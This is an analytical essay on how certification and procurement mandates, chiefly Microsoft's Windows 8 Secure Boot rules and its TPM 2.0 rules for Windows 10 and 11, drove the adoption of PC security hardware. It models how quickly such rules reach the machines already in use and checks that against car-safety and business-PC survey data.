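# Certification and procurement mandates as accelerators of security hardware adoption

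## What a hardware mandate is and how it reaches machines in use

A hardware mandate requires computers to have or use a given security feature, and is backed by a sanction or the loss of some benefit. Companies can impose mandates as well as governments. Microsoft sets the conditions a PC must meet to carry its Windows certification, the US Defense Department sets the terms on which it buys computers, and the largest cloud companies write specifications for the chips in their own servers. All of them have used their position to get security hardware into machines. Some organisations are in a similar position with AI accelerators, the data-centre chips that train and run AI models.

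Security hardware needs a push from mandates because buyers and programmers wait for each other. A security chip does almost nothing until software uses it, so a PC buyer pays now for a benefit that may never come. Software makers have little reason to write for a chip that few of their customers own. Leendert VanDoorn of the chipmaker AMD said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Solving the TPM Uptake Challenge*, "To have adoption, you need the applications to be there." PC makers also sold the chip as an extra on expensive models, which kept the number of owners low.

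### The deadlock as a model

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models technology adoption using the fraction of users who have already adopted, x, the benefit to each adopter, B(x), and the cost of adopting, c. A user adopts once B(x) is greater than c. If B(x) is below c when x is small, nobody adopts first, even if everyone would gain by adopting together. Adoption continues without help once x passes the tipping point, where B(x) reaches c.

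The model's benefit curve is B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1, so the benefit is zero when nobody has adopted and M when everybody has. The tipping point is then (e^c − 1)/(e^M − 1). If M = 3 and c = 2, for example, universal adoption would leave each user better off by one unit, but adoption stalls if fewer than about a third of users have adopted.

A mandate penalises users who don't adopt. If it covers everyone, the penalty has to exceed c, because the first adopter gets no other benefit. A partial mandate only has to get enough users to adopt to pass the tipping point, and a rule that one very large buyer sets for its own purchases is in effect a partial mandate. Gentler options include subsidising the technology, bundling it with something useful to early adopters, or starting inside one large organisation, as when companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.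 Ozment and Schechter also note that compulsion leaves some users worse off even when the total gain is positive, and whoever imposes the mandate must either compensate them or face their resistance.

The model concerns internet protocols, where adopters benefit directly from one another's adoption. The benefit of a security chip depends instead on software makers, who take time to respond and may not respond at all. So a mandate could put the chip in most machines without ending the deadlock.

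### The hardware

Most of the PC history concerns the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a standardised component that stores keys and records what software a computer started. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* describes it as a passive component that receives commands and returns responses, and that depends on the PC maker to connect it properly to the rest of the system. A key marked as non-exportable cannot leave the TPM, and malware has a harder time falsifying the TPM's startup record than one kept by software alone. Version 1.2 came before version 2.0. A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard, a block inside another chip package, or a firmware TPM, which runs inside the main processor or chipset. Firmware TPMs matter for adoption because they are cheap. Chris Hallum of Microsoft told Infosecurity Magazine that the company was working on them to reach a cost that made sense for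 small, inexpensive devices.

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that starts only software signed by a trusted key. The firmware checks each piece of startup software against a list of trusted signatures and a list of revoked ones, and it blocks anything that is revoked or not on the trusted list. A TPM records which software ran but does not block it. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) warns administrators that having a TPM does not mean Secure Boot is on.

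Both features depend on a root of trust, the component that must work correctly for all later security checks on a device to be reliable. In a typical chain, code in read-only memory checks the bootloader, and the bootloader checks the core of the operating system. Nothing checks the root of trust itself, so designers put it in hardware or in memory that is hard to alter.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, splits the process into roles. The device (the "attester") produces evidence, a "verifier" compares it with a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide how to treat the device. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's server might decline to transact with a machine that cannot show it is in a good state. A service can therefore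 check for a mandated feature instead of taking the owner's word for it.

### Five stages between a standard and its use

"Adoption" of a feature can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement over whether a mandate worked comes from mixing them up.

| Stage | What is true at this point | Rules that act on it directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specified | A published design exists | Few; a large buyer may write its own specification |
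| Available in silicon | A supplier sells a chip, or firmware for one, that implements the design | Purchasing rules of a buyer large enough to order a new part |
| Shipped | New machines contain the feature | Certification and procurement mandates |
| Switched on | The feature is active on the machine | Certification mandates that require it on by default; conditions of use |
| Used | Software or a service depends on it | Conditions of use |

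A certification mandate is a platform owner's rule that a device must have a feature to be certified for its platform. A procurement mandate is a buyer's rule about what its own purchases must contain. A condition of use applies later in adoption and prevents a service, program or upgrade from running unless the feature is present or turned on. Liability rules, which make the party without the feature pay for losses, also apply at these later stages, but they let the device's owner go without the feature and accept the risk.

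The gaps between stages can last years. According to the NSA, Secure Boot entered the published firmware standard in 2006. Yet most computers released before Windows 8 (2012) did not support it, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*. A speaker in Infosecurity Magazine's *Defining and Selling Trusted Computing* explained more generally that programmers can rewrite software quickly, but hardware makers need years to implement even a standard they accept.

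TPM adoption stalled at a later stage, after the chips had shipped but before owners switched them on. Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*, from about 2011, reported that nearly all business PCs contained a TPM and that owners were using no more than 1 to 2 percent of them. The usage estimate deserves some suspicion because it came from Steven Sprague, chief executive of Wave Systems, which specialised in TPM consulting, and because nobody could count active TPMs.

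Shubina, Bratus and colleagues (2010), in *The Diversity of TPMs and its Effects on Development*, searched the code-hosting site SourceForge four years after TPMs became common in new PCs and found 11 relevant projects, three of which only emulated the chip. They also report that new PCs usually arrived with the TPM disabled. The owner had to turn it on in the firmware menu (often under "Security Settings", with no mention of TPM), load utility software, and take ownership of the chip before generating keys with it. Hallum recalled that Windows 7 users would press "cancel" when a pre-boot screen asked them to approve a change to something they had never heard of.

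Those PCs would have met a mandate that required only that the feature be shipped. A requirement that the feature be on by default therefore matters more than it may seem to. For the same reason, a procurement rule does little to get the feature turned on unless the buyer also tells its administrators to configure the machines.

### How fast a rule on new machines reaches old ones

Rules about new machines change the shipment share, the fraction of newly sold machines that have the feature. Security depends more on the installed base, meaning all machines in use at a given time. A short derivation relates the two.

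Suppose N machines are in use. Each year a fraction d of them retire and the total grows at rate g, so yearly sales must be (g + d)N. If a fraction s of new machines complies, the number of compliant machines rises by s(g + d)N a year and falls by d times the number already in use. Write p for the compliant share of the installed base. Allowing for growth in the total, p changes at the rate (g + d)(s − p). Starting from none, the share after t years is

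p(t) = s(1 − e^(−(g+d)t)).

If a share p₀ already has the feature at the start, the result is s − (s − p₀)e^(−(g+d)t).

If the number of PCs in use stays constant, their average life is six years (so d = 1/6) and every new PC complies from the first day, then 57% of PCs in use have the feature after five years. Half have it after about 4.2 years, and 90% only after nearly 14. The six-year life is an assumption. Signal65's *The Case for PC Confidence in 2026* puts the typical refresh cycle at about five years, but a PC that its first owner replaces may stay in use with someone else. With a five-year average life, 63% would have the feature after five years.

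Growth enters the formula the same way as retirement, so the make-up of a fast-growing fleet, such as that of AI accelerators, changes faster than its machines wear out.

The weakest assumption is that a machine is equally likely to retire at any age. If every PC lasted exactly six years, 83% would comply after five years and all of them after six. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) uses that kind of calculation for American cars. With about 10 million sales a year and a fleet of 240 million, replacing every car would take at least 24 years, even if a feature were standard on new cars from the start.

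Car registration records provide a check on the arithmetic because they show which vehicles are in use. US rules have required electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, on new light vehicles since September 2011. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), 80% of registered vehicles had it as standard or optional equipment by 2023, and 95% should by 2034. The share without it would shrink from 20% to 5% in eleven years, or about 12% a year. The 24-year sum implies only 4% a year, presumably because it doesn't account for the fact that the cars still without the feature are all old and owners scrap old cars sooner. The formula therefore probably underestimates the pace of replacement in the late stages, for PCs as well.

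Forecasts can also be too early. Americans have been keeping cars longer, and Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) gave 2029 as the expected date for the same 95%, five years earlier than the newer estimate.

PC replacement is no steadier. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reported that shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. A Gartner analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *PC shipments register sharp decline as buyers hold off* attributed the decline to higher prices, which made replacement less affordable for consumers. If owners permanently replaced PCs a fifth more slowly, the five-year figure in the example would drop from 57% to 49%, even if the rule and compliance with it stayed the same.

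### Exemptions, and the advantage of activation

Many mandates exempt designs already on sale. Microsoft's TPM 2.0 requirement of July 2016, for instance, covered only new models and existing ones that received a major hardware update. Suppose, again for illustration, that PC models stay on sale for two years and makers replace them at an even pace. The compliant share of new sales then climbs from zero to 100% over two years. The compliant share of the installed base reaches 48% after five years, instead of 57% without the exemption, and passes half after 5.2 years instead of 4.2. If makers all keep their exempt models for the full two years before launching anything compliant, the figures are 39% and 6.2 years. Lead time, the interval between a mandate's announcement and the date it takes effect, adds further delay when adoption is measured from the announcement, unless makers move early.

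Even a rule with no exemptions and perfect compliance cannot raise adoption faster than the curve for s = 1. Once every new machine complies, a larger fine does not speed adoption, because the machines that still lack the hardware have already been bought and will change only when their owners replace them.

Activating chips that are already installed avoids this limit. If half of all PCs in use contain a chip that is switched off, and a condition of use persuades four-fifths of their owners to turn it on, the active share reaches 40% as fast as people can change a setting. A rule on new sales that starts from nothing needs about three years to reach the same share. Sprague's sales pitch in Dark Reading was that companies could gain quickly from chips they already owned. Activation was slower in practice, and his showcase customer, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had only begun a deployment to 30,000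 of its 150,000 users.

Activation can reach only the machines that contain the hardware, so it depends on some earlier rule or trend having put the hardware there. A condition of use can indirectly raise the share of machines with the hardware by making those without the feature less useful, so that owners retire them early. This raises d in the formula, and those owners give up a working computer.

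### Adoption after a mandate and adoption because of it

This arithmetic shows how adoption grows after a rule takes effect, but not how much of that growth the rule caused. If 60% of new PCs would have had the feature anyway, 34% of PCs in use would have it after five years without a rule, compared with 57% under full compliance. The mandate accounts for the difference of 23 percentage points. If the voluntary share was already rising, the mandate contributed less, and mostly sped up adoption that would have happened later.

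By the 2004 model year, seven years before the requirement covered all light vehicles, stability control was already standard on 23% of US model lines and optional on another 14%. Automatic emergency braking was standard on 6% of model lines in 2015 and 78% in 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute notes that carmakers were acting on a voluntary commitment during that period, but a federal regulator helped broker it, so the increase is not a clear example of the market acting alone.

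Manufacturers that act before a rule takes effect bias the count the other way. Well before the 2016 rule, Hallum told Infosecurity Magazine that Microsoft expected to require TPMs for certification by 2015. A manufacturer that fitted them in 2014 to be ready would appear in the sales data as a voluntary adopter, even though it was responding to the coming rule. There is also a selection effect, because platform owners and large buyers tend to require a feature once suppliers can deliver it cheaply, which is when adoption would have sped up anyway.

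The best evidence that a mandate increased adoption would be a comparison with similar machines from the same years that the rule did not cover, or a jump at the effective date too sharp to be a continuation of the earlier trend. Without either, all growth since the mandate's announcement can serve as a rough upper limit on its effect. Subtracting the growth expected from the earlier trend gives a lower estimate, but the true effect could be smaller still, because adoption often accelerates without a mandate.

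## Microsoft's Windows 8 certification and Secure Boot, 2011–2013

Adoption of Secure Boot in new PCs rose suddenly, which makes the mandate's effect easier to see. Most earlier PCs lacked Secure Boot, but every PC that Microsoft certified for Windows 8 had to ship with it enabled. PC makers were formally free to ignore the rule.

### How certification binds a PC maker

For Windows 8, Microsoft renamed its Windows Logo programme the Windows Hardware Certification Program, according to its *Windows 8 Hardware Certification Requirements*. A maker whose model met the rules could sell it as certified. Microsoft's *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems*, in an edition from after September 2013, calls the rules "guidelines" that a company can follow to earn certification, so the scheme was formally voluntary.

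A PC maker that skipped certification lost the logo and probably some money. Brockmeier (2011), in *An update on UEFI secure boot*, wrote that most PC makers would want the logo "and the marketing funds that likely accompany the program", which made Secure Boot "more or less mandatory". The marketing funds are Brockmeier's inference. A maker that joined also signed a contract, the Logo License Agreement, which Microsoft's *Windows Certification Newsletter* (2013) mentions. Mackie (2012), in *Windows 8 'Secure Boot' Issue Could Apply Only to ARM Hardware*, expected hardware builders to read the word "must" in the requirements as contractual language. Dell seems to have read it that way, telling customers in *UEFI and Secure Boot* that manufacturers faced a new requirement to ship all Windows 8 systems with Secure Boot on.

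Windows 8 could run on uncertified PCs, although Microsoft's own documentation for IT staff claimed that it "will only run on certified computers". Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, pointed out in a comment under Brockmeier's article that Windows 8 boots on PCs with the older type of firmware. The same Microsoft page also describes a watermark that Windows may display when Secure Boot is off, so Windows evidently runs without Secure Boot. Certification was therefore not a condition of use, but an uncertified PC would be sold without the label its competitors had. For a large brand, that was probably enough to make the rule binding, though how much of the pressure came from money is guesswork.

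To prove compliance, the maker ran Microsoft's test kit on the machine and submitted the results. The kit also tested any optional features it detected. Secure Boot had its own manual test, which took about 90 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot Manual Logo Test*, the tester cleared all the Secure Boot keys, started the machine from USB sticks, and repeated the procedure with a different boot order. The test checked whether the firmware authenticated startup software and updates to its keys, and returned a pass or a fail.

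Microsoft also loosened rules that proved too demanding. In the later edition of the requirements, it withdrew several, including one for TPM 2.0, to give PC makers "greater flexibility". It left the corresponding tests in the kit but supplied filters so that machines that didn't meet the withdrawn requirements could still pass.

### What the rule required

Secure Boot is part of UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface), the standard for PC startup firmware that replaced BIOS. It relies on a hierarchy of keys, which *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* (Manan and van der Hoeven) explains to manufacturers. The PC maker holds the platform key at the top. Below it are the key exchange keys, whose holders can update the firmware's trusted and forbidden lists.

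To get a PC certified, its maker had to put Microsoft's certificate for Windows on the trusted list so that Windows could start. The maker also had to include a Microsoft key among the key exchange keys, which let Microsoft revoke bad startup software after the PC had left the factory. PC makers kept the top key and could add other companies' certificates to the trusted list on x86 machines, which use the Intel or AMD type of processor found in most PCs.

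The certification rules did not allow firmware to offer an option to start a program that had failed the Secure Boot check. To run such a program, a user first had to turn Secure Boot off in the firmware menu. The rules also barred software from turning it off, since malware could then do the same.

The December 2011 document, which Mackie quotes, required x86 machines to have a way to turn Secure Boot off and a Custom Mode, in which a person at the machine could change the trusted keys. It prohibited both on machines with ARM processors, the type common in phones and tablets. The later edition kept this distinction and specified how the rules applied to servers.

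| Rule | x86 client PCs | ARM client devices | x86 servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have Secure Boot | Required | Required | Optional |
| Ship with it on | Required | Required | Optional |
| Let the owner turn it off | Required | Forbidden | Required if the server has Secure Boot |
| Let the owner change the keys | Required | Forbidden | Required if the server has Secure Boot |

Server administrators could also disable Secure Boot remotely over an authenticated management connection. On ARM devices with a low-power standby mode, the trusted list could contain only the certificate for Windows, which excluded Linux suppliers' keys.

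Besides exempting servers, the Secure Boot requirement did not cover models certified only for Windows 7, because it applied to systems certified for Windows 8 and later. It also did not cover older PCs that their owners upgraded to Windows 8, because certification concerned what manufacturers shipped. In the earlier installed-base arithmetic, the requirement therefore affected only new machines.

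### From specification to shipment

Secure Boot was in the UEFI specification for years before Windows 8 used it. The NSA dates it to 2006, but according to *The Secure Boot Journey* (jathanism, 2013), a set of notes on a talk by Garrett, the 2006 version described how to sign drivers and the 2008 version described how to validate startup software. Windows 8 relied on version 2.3.1, which the UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintains the standard, released on 11 April 2011.

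Microsoft disclosed the logo requirement in slides in September 2011 and published the full document in December. vzimmer (2011), in *Windows 8 Hardware Certification Requirements*, linked to it on 22 December and noted that platform builders often called its contents "logo requirements". A companion rule requiring client PCs to start in UEFI mode by default took effect on 1 March 2012. Windows 8 PCs went on sale that October, giving manufacturers about 13 months from the first disclosure and 18 from the release of the specification.

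Under the certification rule, every certified Windows 8 client PC should have shipped with Secure Boot. The rule doesn't establish what share of all PCs sold had it, because some were still built for Windows 7. As a rough upper limit, just under a fifth of PCs in use would have had Secure Boot by the end of 2013 if PCs lasted six years on average, their total number stayed constant, and every new PC complied from October 2012. The real figure would have been lower because not every new PC was a certified Windows 8 machine.

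Even fewer would have had Secure Boot switched on. Microsoft controlled the factory setting, but x86 owners could change it, and some companies had a reason to. Dell warned business customers that the new PCs might need different disk partitions, updated installation tools and a different method of booting over the network. It advised them to find ways to keep using their current set-up until they had made these changes, and one way was to turn Secure Boot off and return to the old startup mode. The default probably kept Secure Boot on for most home users, who rarely open a firmware menu, but the certification rule didn't guarantee this.

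### The dispute over who decides what boots

Garrett set out the objection on his blog on 20 September 2011. No central authority issued the keys that PC firmware trusted, so an operating system supplier had to persuade each PC maker to include its key. Microsoft could do so through the logo programme. In a passage Brockmeier quotes, Garrett wrote, "No other vendor has the same position of power over the hardware vendors". A PC with only Microsoft's and the PC maker's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux.

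Signing Linux was possible but awkward. Garrett read the licence of GRUB 2, a common Linux boot loader, as requiring whoever signed it to hand over the signing keys, which would make the signature worthless. A commenter replied that this applied only to software sold as part of a device, and so not to Red Hat. Garrett also expected the kernel, the core of the operating system, to become part of the boot loader. Every kernel would then need a signature, making it impractical for users to build their own. A Linux supplier that solved both problems would still have to get its key into every manufacturer's firmware.

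At that point no published rule required an off switch for Secure Boot. Garrett thought some PCs would lack one, because firmware suppliers tend to do the minimum needed for their market. OSnews' *Microsoft Responds to Secure Boot* reported that hardware vendors had confirmed this to Red Hat. Within days, Mangefeste replied for Microsoft in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI* that "At the end of the day, the customer is in control of their PC." He cited a Samsung tablet with an off switch as evidence, but left manufacturers to decide how to provide one. Mark Doran, president of the UEFI Forum, told Brockmeier that he could find nobody planning a machine without the switch, apart from kiosks.

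Three months later, the certification document required x86 PCs to have a switch for turning off Secure Boot. The timing suggests that the protest worked, but compatibility with older versions of Windows seems a better explanation. Mackie attributes this explanation to the Software Freedom Law Center, a legal group that supports free software. Without the switch, new x86 PCs could not have run Windows XP or Windows 7, and Microsoft would have angered its own customers. ARM machines had no earlier Windows to run, so compatibility also accounts for the ban on the switch there, which the protest did not prevent.

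The option to disable Secure Boot didn't satisfy Garrett. In October 2011 he wrote that nobody benefits if installing Linux means disabling a legitimate security feature, and that explaining a setting with a different name on every PC would be "a support nightmare". Custom Mode partly met his objection by letting owners add their own keys, but newcomers to Linux still had to use the firmware menu.

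Microsoft's signature allowed Linux to start on these PCs without a change of settings. Certified x86 PCs had to trust boot loaders that Microsoft signed, and Microsoft offered to sign other suppliers' software. Garrett wrote a small boot loader called shim and released it around the start of December 2012. The firmware starts shim because Microsoft has signed it, and shim then checks the next program against keys that it carries or that the owner has approved. A Linux distribution could therefore use shim without getting a key from Microsoft, as TrueSatan wrote on the technology site Slashdot in *Matthew Garrett Makes Available Secure Bootloader For Linux Distros*.

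Even before that release, Garrett had conceded to the 2012 Linux Security Summit that users would be able to boot Linux on certified hardware, as Edge (2012) reports in *LSS*. In March 2013 he commented on LWN's *Linux users file EU complaint against Microsoft (Reuters)* (2013) that he had not yet seen a credible report of anyone being unable to turn Secure Boot off. Many complaints came from people booting old versions of Linux that handled UEFI badly.

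Garrett's point about power holds up better. By early 2013 Microsoft was reviewing signing requests by hand twice a week. It refused modules that would let untrusted code run, and anything under GPLv3, the licence he had worried about. Linux suppliers could get their software to boot on a certified PC with its factory settings, but only on terms set by Microsoft, their competitor.

In January 2013 Almunia (2013), in *Parliamentary question*, answered for the European Commission that it had no evidence of a breach of competition law. He said PC makers "can decide" to give users a way to turn off Secure Boot. This was wrong for certified machines, since x86 makers had to provide that option and ARM makers were not allowed to. A group of Spanish Linux users still filed a complaint that March.

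Microsoft could withdraw the x86 guarantee, as its plans for Windows 10 showed. *Windows 10 to lock out Linux with non-disableable Secure Boot* (Neowin, 2015) reported on a slide that Microsoft presented at a hardware conference in Shenzhen in March 2015. The slide still required Secure Boot to be on but let manufacturers decide whether users could turn it off. The specifications were not yet final. A Fedora mailing-list post (2020) quotes a later Windows specification that made both the off switch and Custom Mode optional in some cases, which the poster took to mean only ARM-based platforms. The change may therefore have mattered less for ordinary PCs than the headlines suggested.

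### What the mandate added

PC firmware was already moving to UEFI before the Windows 8 mandate, so the mandate contributed little to that shift. In *UEFI Ecosystem Update*, a joint Intel and Microsoft presentation from 2011, Xiong and Mangefeste put UEFI at more than half of worldwide shipments of machines with Intel-type processors. Both companies were promoting UEFI, but the trend also had a practical cause, since Windows needed UEFI to start from disks larger than 2.2 terabytes. An earlier Microsoft logo rule had required UEFI on PCs with such disks from December 2010.

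Microsoft's Windows 8 certification rules deserve credit for getting PCs to use UEFI. In 2011, most UEFI machines still started in a mode that imitated the old BIOS, and Dell found that most of its customers stayed in that mode even when UEFI was available. The Windows 8 rules made UEFI mode the default and prohibited firmware from falling back to the old mode unless the user chose it.

Secure Boot had hardly begun to spread before Microsoft required it, though parts of it had been in the specification for years. The final specification was not independent of Microsoft either, since Xiong and Mangefeste list its Secure Boot chapters among Microsoft's contributions. Without the mandate, some makers would probably have offered Secure Boot on business models, as they had with TPMs. Competing makers seem much less likely to have all turned it on by default, because each would have risked compatibility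 problems for a feature that few buyers asked for. The mandate therefore probably caused nearly all of the early growth in PCs shipping with Secure Boot on. Servers from the same years would be a good test of this, since Microsoft let them ship without it.

The UEFI trend still mattered because it made the mandate easier to meet. Manufacturers needed no extra chip, since Secure Boot does not depend on a TPM. Xiong and Mangefeste told them to reserve at least 64 kilobytes of storage for keys and estimated that each signature check would add 3.6 to 15.6 milliseconds to startup. Half the market already had UEFI firmware. In 2006, the same rule would have required most manufacturers to replace their firmware first, and 13 months would hardly have been enough.

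## Microsoft's TPM 2.0 rules for Windows 10 and Windows 11

Secure Boot was easy to require because it needed only new firmware. Requiring a TPM was harder because many consumer PCs had none, and Microsoft abandoned its first attempt to do so before the deadline. From 28 July 2016, it then certified new PC models for Windows 10 only if they shipped with TPM 2.0 switched on. In 2021, it made TPM 2.0 a condition of upgrading to Windows 11, which affected PCs that people already owned.

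### How much warning PC makers had

*Microsoft is boosting security through hardware in Windows 10 PCs, phones* (Shah, 2016) reported the Windows 10 TPM 2.0 rule on 13 April 2016, when PC makers had three and a half months left to comply. PC makers had known about the rule since long before the article appeared.

Microsoft published its certification requirements for Windows 8.1 on 4 June 2013. A TechPowerUp forum user quoted a passage from the preview edition that required every new system manufacturers submitted after 1 January 2015 to have TPM 2.0. PC Perspective's *New Hardware Certification Requirements for Windows 8.1 Coming in 2014* (2013) had reported the deadline by July. This was presumably the requirement that Hallum had told Infosecurity Magazine to expect by 2015.

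The withdrawal is harder to date. In December 2013 Microsoft removed or changed 28 rules, but the list in its *Windows Hardware Certification requirement changes effective January 1, 2014* (2013) does not include TPM 2.0. A later revision made TPM 2.0 optional on most Windows 8 and 8.1 machines. According to Microsoft, PCs with connected standby, a low-power mode that keeps the machine online, still needed it.

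Microsoft revived the requirement with Windows 10. At a hardware conference in Shenzhen in March 2015, it told PC makers that a TPM would be optional at first and that version 2.0 would become compulsory a year after the system's release. The Next Web's *Here's what you'll need to run Windows 10* (2015) covered the presentation on 18 March. The lead time from that date was just over 16 months, slightly longer than the 13 months for Secure Boot. It was more than three years if counted from June 2013, but PC makers had little reason to keep preparing for a rule that Microsoft had cancelled.

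The false start with the 2015 deadline makes the effect of the 2016 rule harder to estimate. According to Shah, many new business laptops, hybrids and tablets with Intel chips already had TPM 2.0 by April 2016. This may not show that adoption was under way without a mandate, because some makers may have designed those machines for the 2015 deadline, and the machines with connected standby needed TPM 2.0 for certification anyway.

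### New models or every PC shipped

TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quoted Microsoft as requiring TPM 2.0 in "all shipping devices" for Windows 10 from July 2016. Taken literally, that would cover every newly made PC, including older models. Microsoft's standing documentation is narrower, applying the rule to new models, and to existing ones only when the maker gives them a major hardware update, such as a new processor or graphics card.

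The broad wording came from a Microsoft blog post, so it was not a reporter's mistake. The narrow version is still more likely to be accurate, because Microsoft enforced the rule through certification, and manufacturers submit test results for each model. A model that Microsoft had certified in 2015 would not have had to pass another test. The abandoned 2013 rule also applied to new submissions.

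This exemption for existing models probably ended fairly soon for the big brands. Intel was about to release new processors, which CIO's *Microsoft makes Windows 10 hardware change for PC security* suggested could arrive in the third quarter of 2016. An existing laptop came under the rule if its maker gave it one of these processors, but a cheap PC that kept the same processor for years could remain exempt.

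Other exemptions were permanent, or at least long-lasting. TPMs remained optional on Windows 10 IoT Core, a cut-down version for small devices such as the Raspberry Pi. Neowin's *TPM 2.0 will be required for devices running Windows 10 IoT Core* reported in 2017 that Microsoft planned to require them in a future release, but Microsoft's later documentation still lists them as optional. Windows Server 2016 needed a TPM only for one specialised security role. Neowin's *Microsoft*, a report on conference slides from 2016, also lists exemptions for special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and PCs that shipped with a customer's own software image. Large companies often order PCs with their own image, so that last exemption could have covered many business machines. According to TechRepublic's *Windows 11*, the rule did not start in China until 2018.

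The rule also did not cover PCs that people assembled themselves, because Microsoft certified finished systems. Many motherboards on sale in 2021 still came with the TPM turned off, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11*. One of the site's writers had bought an Intel Core i7-6700K in 2016 and found no TPM option in the motherboard's firmware menu. These boards took the same processors as certified PCs but often had the TPM off, so Microsoft's rule probably did change the default setting on the PCs it covered.

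### Compliance without a new chip

Microsoft made the mandate much cheaper by accepting firmware TPMs. TPM 1.2 came as a separate chip, but version 2.0 could also run as firmware, so device makers could meet the requirement without buying an extra part. Cherry (2016) told business customers in *Windows 10 Devices Require TPM 2.0* that Windows uses any compatible TPM in the same way and that certification would accept either form.

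Intel's firmware TPM appears in firmware menus as PTT and AMD's as PSP fTPM. With a suitable processor, a PC maker only had to build support into its firmware and ship the machine with the setting on. An add-on TPM module normally retailed for about $25 in 2021, according to TechSpot. A manufacturer would have paid less for a chip, but the cost of any extra part matters on a cheap PC. According to Shah, cheap PCs were the ones that typically had no TPM before the rule. A separate chip is also awkward in small devices that must use little power.

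Some buyers would not accept the firmware version. Governments and regulated industries sometimes insist on TPM parts that have passed their own certification, so makers of business PCs might still have had to fit separate chips for these buyers.

TPM 2.0 also works only when a PC starts in native UEFI mode, but the Windows 8 rules had already made that the default on certified PCs.

### Windows 11 and PCs already in use

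When Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, it offered a free upgrade to Windows 10 users whose PCs met the hardware requirements. These included TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot, 4 gigabytes of memory and a processor from an approved list. Microsoft's guidance at first described TPM 1.2 as the "hard floor", but within days the company corrected the minimum to version 2.0, according to CRN's *Microsoft Now Says Windows 11 TPM Requirement Is For Version 2.0*.

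The processor list excluded more PCs than the TPM requirement did. It left out nearly every processor older than Intel's eighth generation, from late 2017, or AMD's Ryzen 2000 series. Steve Dispensa, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that all the supported chipsets should have TPM 2.0, so the TPM was "not generally a blocking requirement". A PC with an unsupported processor still failed the requirements even if its owner turned on a TPM or bought one.

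Many owners of newer PCs only had to turn on the TPM in their firmware settings. TechSpot expected machines between one and three years old to pass Microsoft's compatibility check after that change. Other owners rushed to buy TPM modules. Within a day of the announcement, retailers had almost none left, and resellers were asking $90 to $100 or more for them. Some buyers presumably had processors that Microsoft would reject even with a TPM installed.

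The condition had gaps. Before the October 2021 release, Microsoft decided to let people install Windows 11 manually on any processor, though it did not guarantee them future updates. PC makers could also ask Microsoft for permission to ship special-purpose and custom systems without an active TPM, according to requirements quoted in *With Microsoft's permission, OEMs can ship Windows 11 PCs without TPM* (Mockingbird, 2021). Microsoft also went on supporting Windows 10 until 14 October 2025, so owners content to stay on it had more than four years before the condition put much pressure on them.

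### How many business PCs qualified

The best data come from Lansweeper, whose software inventories the computers on business networks. The company sells help with Windows 11 migration, so it had some interest in finding a problem, but it counts machines by scanning them rather than by surveying people. Its 2021 sample covered about 30 million Windows devices in 60,000 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses*. Hypertext reported the 2022 results, and Dochy (2023) published the next set for Lansweeper in *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?*.

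| Workstations | Autumn 2021 | Autumn 2022 | October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devices in the whole sample | About 30 million | About 30 million | About 33 million |
| Processor passed | 44.4% | 57.26% | 67.57% |
| TPM passed | 52.55% | Not given | 74.80% |
| TPM failed | Over 19% | Not given | Just under 9% |
| TPM incompatible or off | 28% | Not given | 16.44% |

The 2021 figures for failed and incompatible TPMs come from My TechDecisions and Computer Weekly. HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11* gives the same pass rate but roughly swaps those two figures. A "failed" TPM was presumably an older version.

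Dochy treats the 67.57% of workstations that passed the processor test as eligible for the automatic upgrade, but they would all be eligible only if they also passed the TPM and memory tests. Some of them surely had the TPM turned off, so the share that was ready to upgrade must have been lower.

In the published figures, 74.80% of workstations passed the TPM test and 67.57% passed the processor test, so at least 7% had an acceptable TPM but an unacceptable processor. The same calculation for 2021 gives at least 8%. The TPM rule did not keep these PCs from qualifying. The figures do not show how many machines failed both tests.

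### Testing the installed-base formula

The 2021 survey came about 5.2 years after the Windows 10 rule took effect, so it is a reasonable test of the formula for the share of PCs in use. An analyst at the market research firm NPD told Tom's Hardware that people replaced computers every four to five years on average. The table gives the expected share in autumn 2021, with and without a two-year phase-in for existing models, assuming that the number of PCs stayed constant, none had TPM 2.0 at the start, and every new PC eventually complied.

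| Average life of a PC | Every new PC complies at once | Existing models phase out evenly over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 73% | 65% |
| 5 years | 65% | 57% |
| 6 years | 58% | 50% |

Lansweeper's 52.55% is lower than all but one of these, even though many business PCs had TPM 2.0 before the rule. If a tenth of all PCs had it by then, the expected share for a five-year PC life and immediate compliance would rise from 65% to 68%, even further above Lansweeper's figure.

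The most likely explanation is that the formula estimates how many PCs contain TPM 2.0, while the survey counted only those in which it was working. Another 28% had a TPM that was incompatible or turned off, and some of these machines must have had a firmware TPM that nobody had enabled. The share of PCs containing TPM 2.0 was therefore between 53% and about 81%. Most of the formula's results fall in that range, but the range is too wide to confirm any one of them. The sample consisted of business machines, so the exemption for custom images may also have lowered the share.

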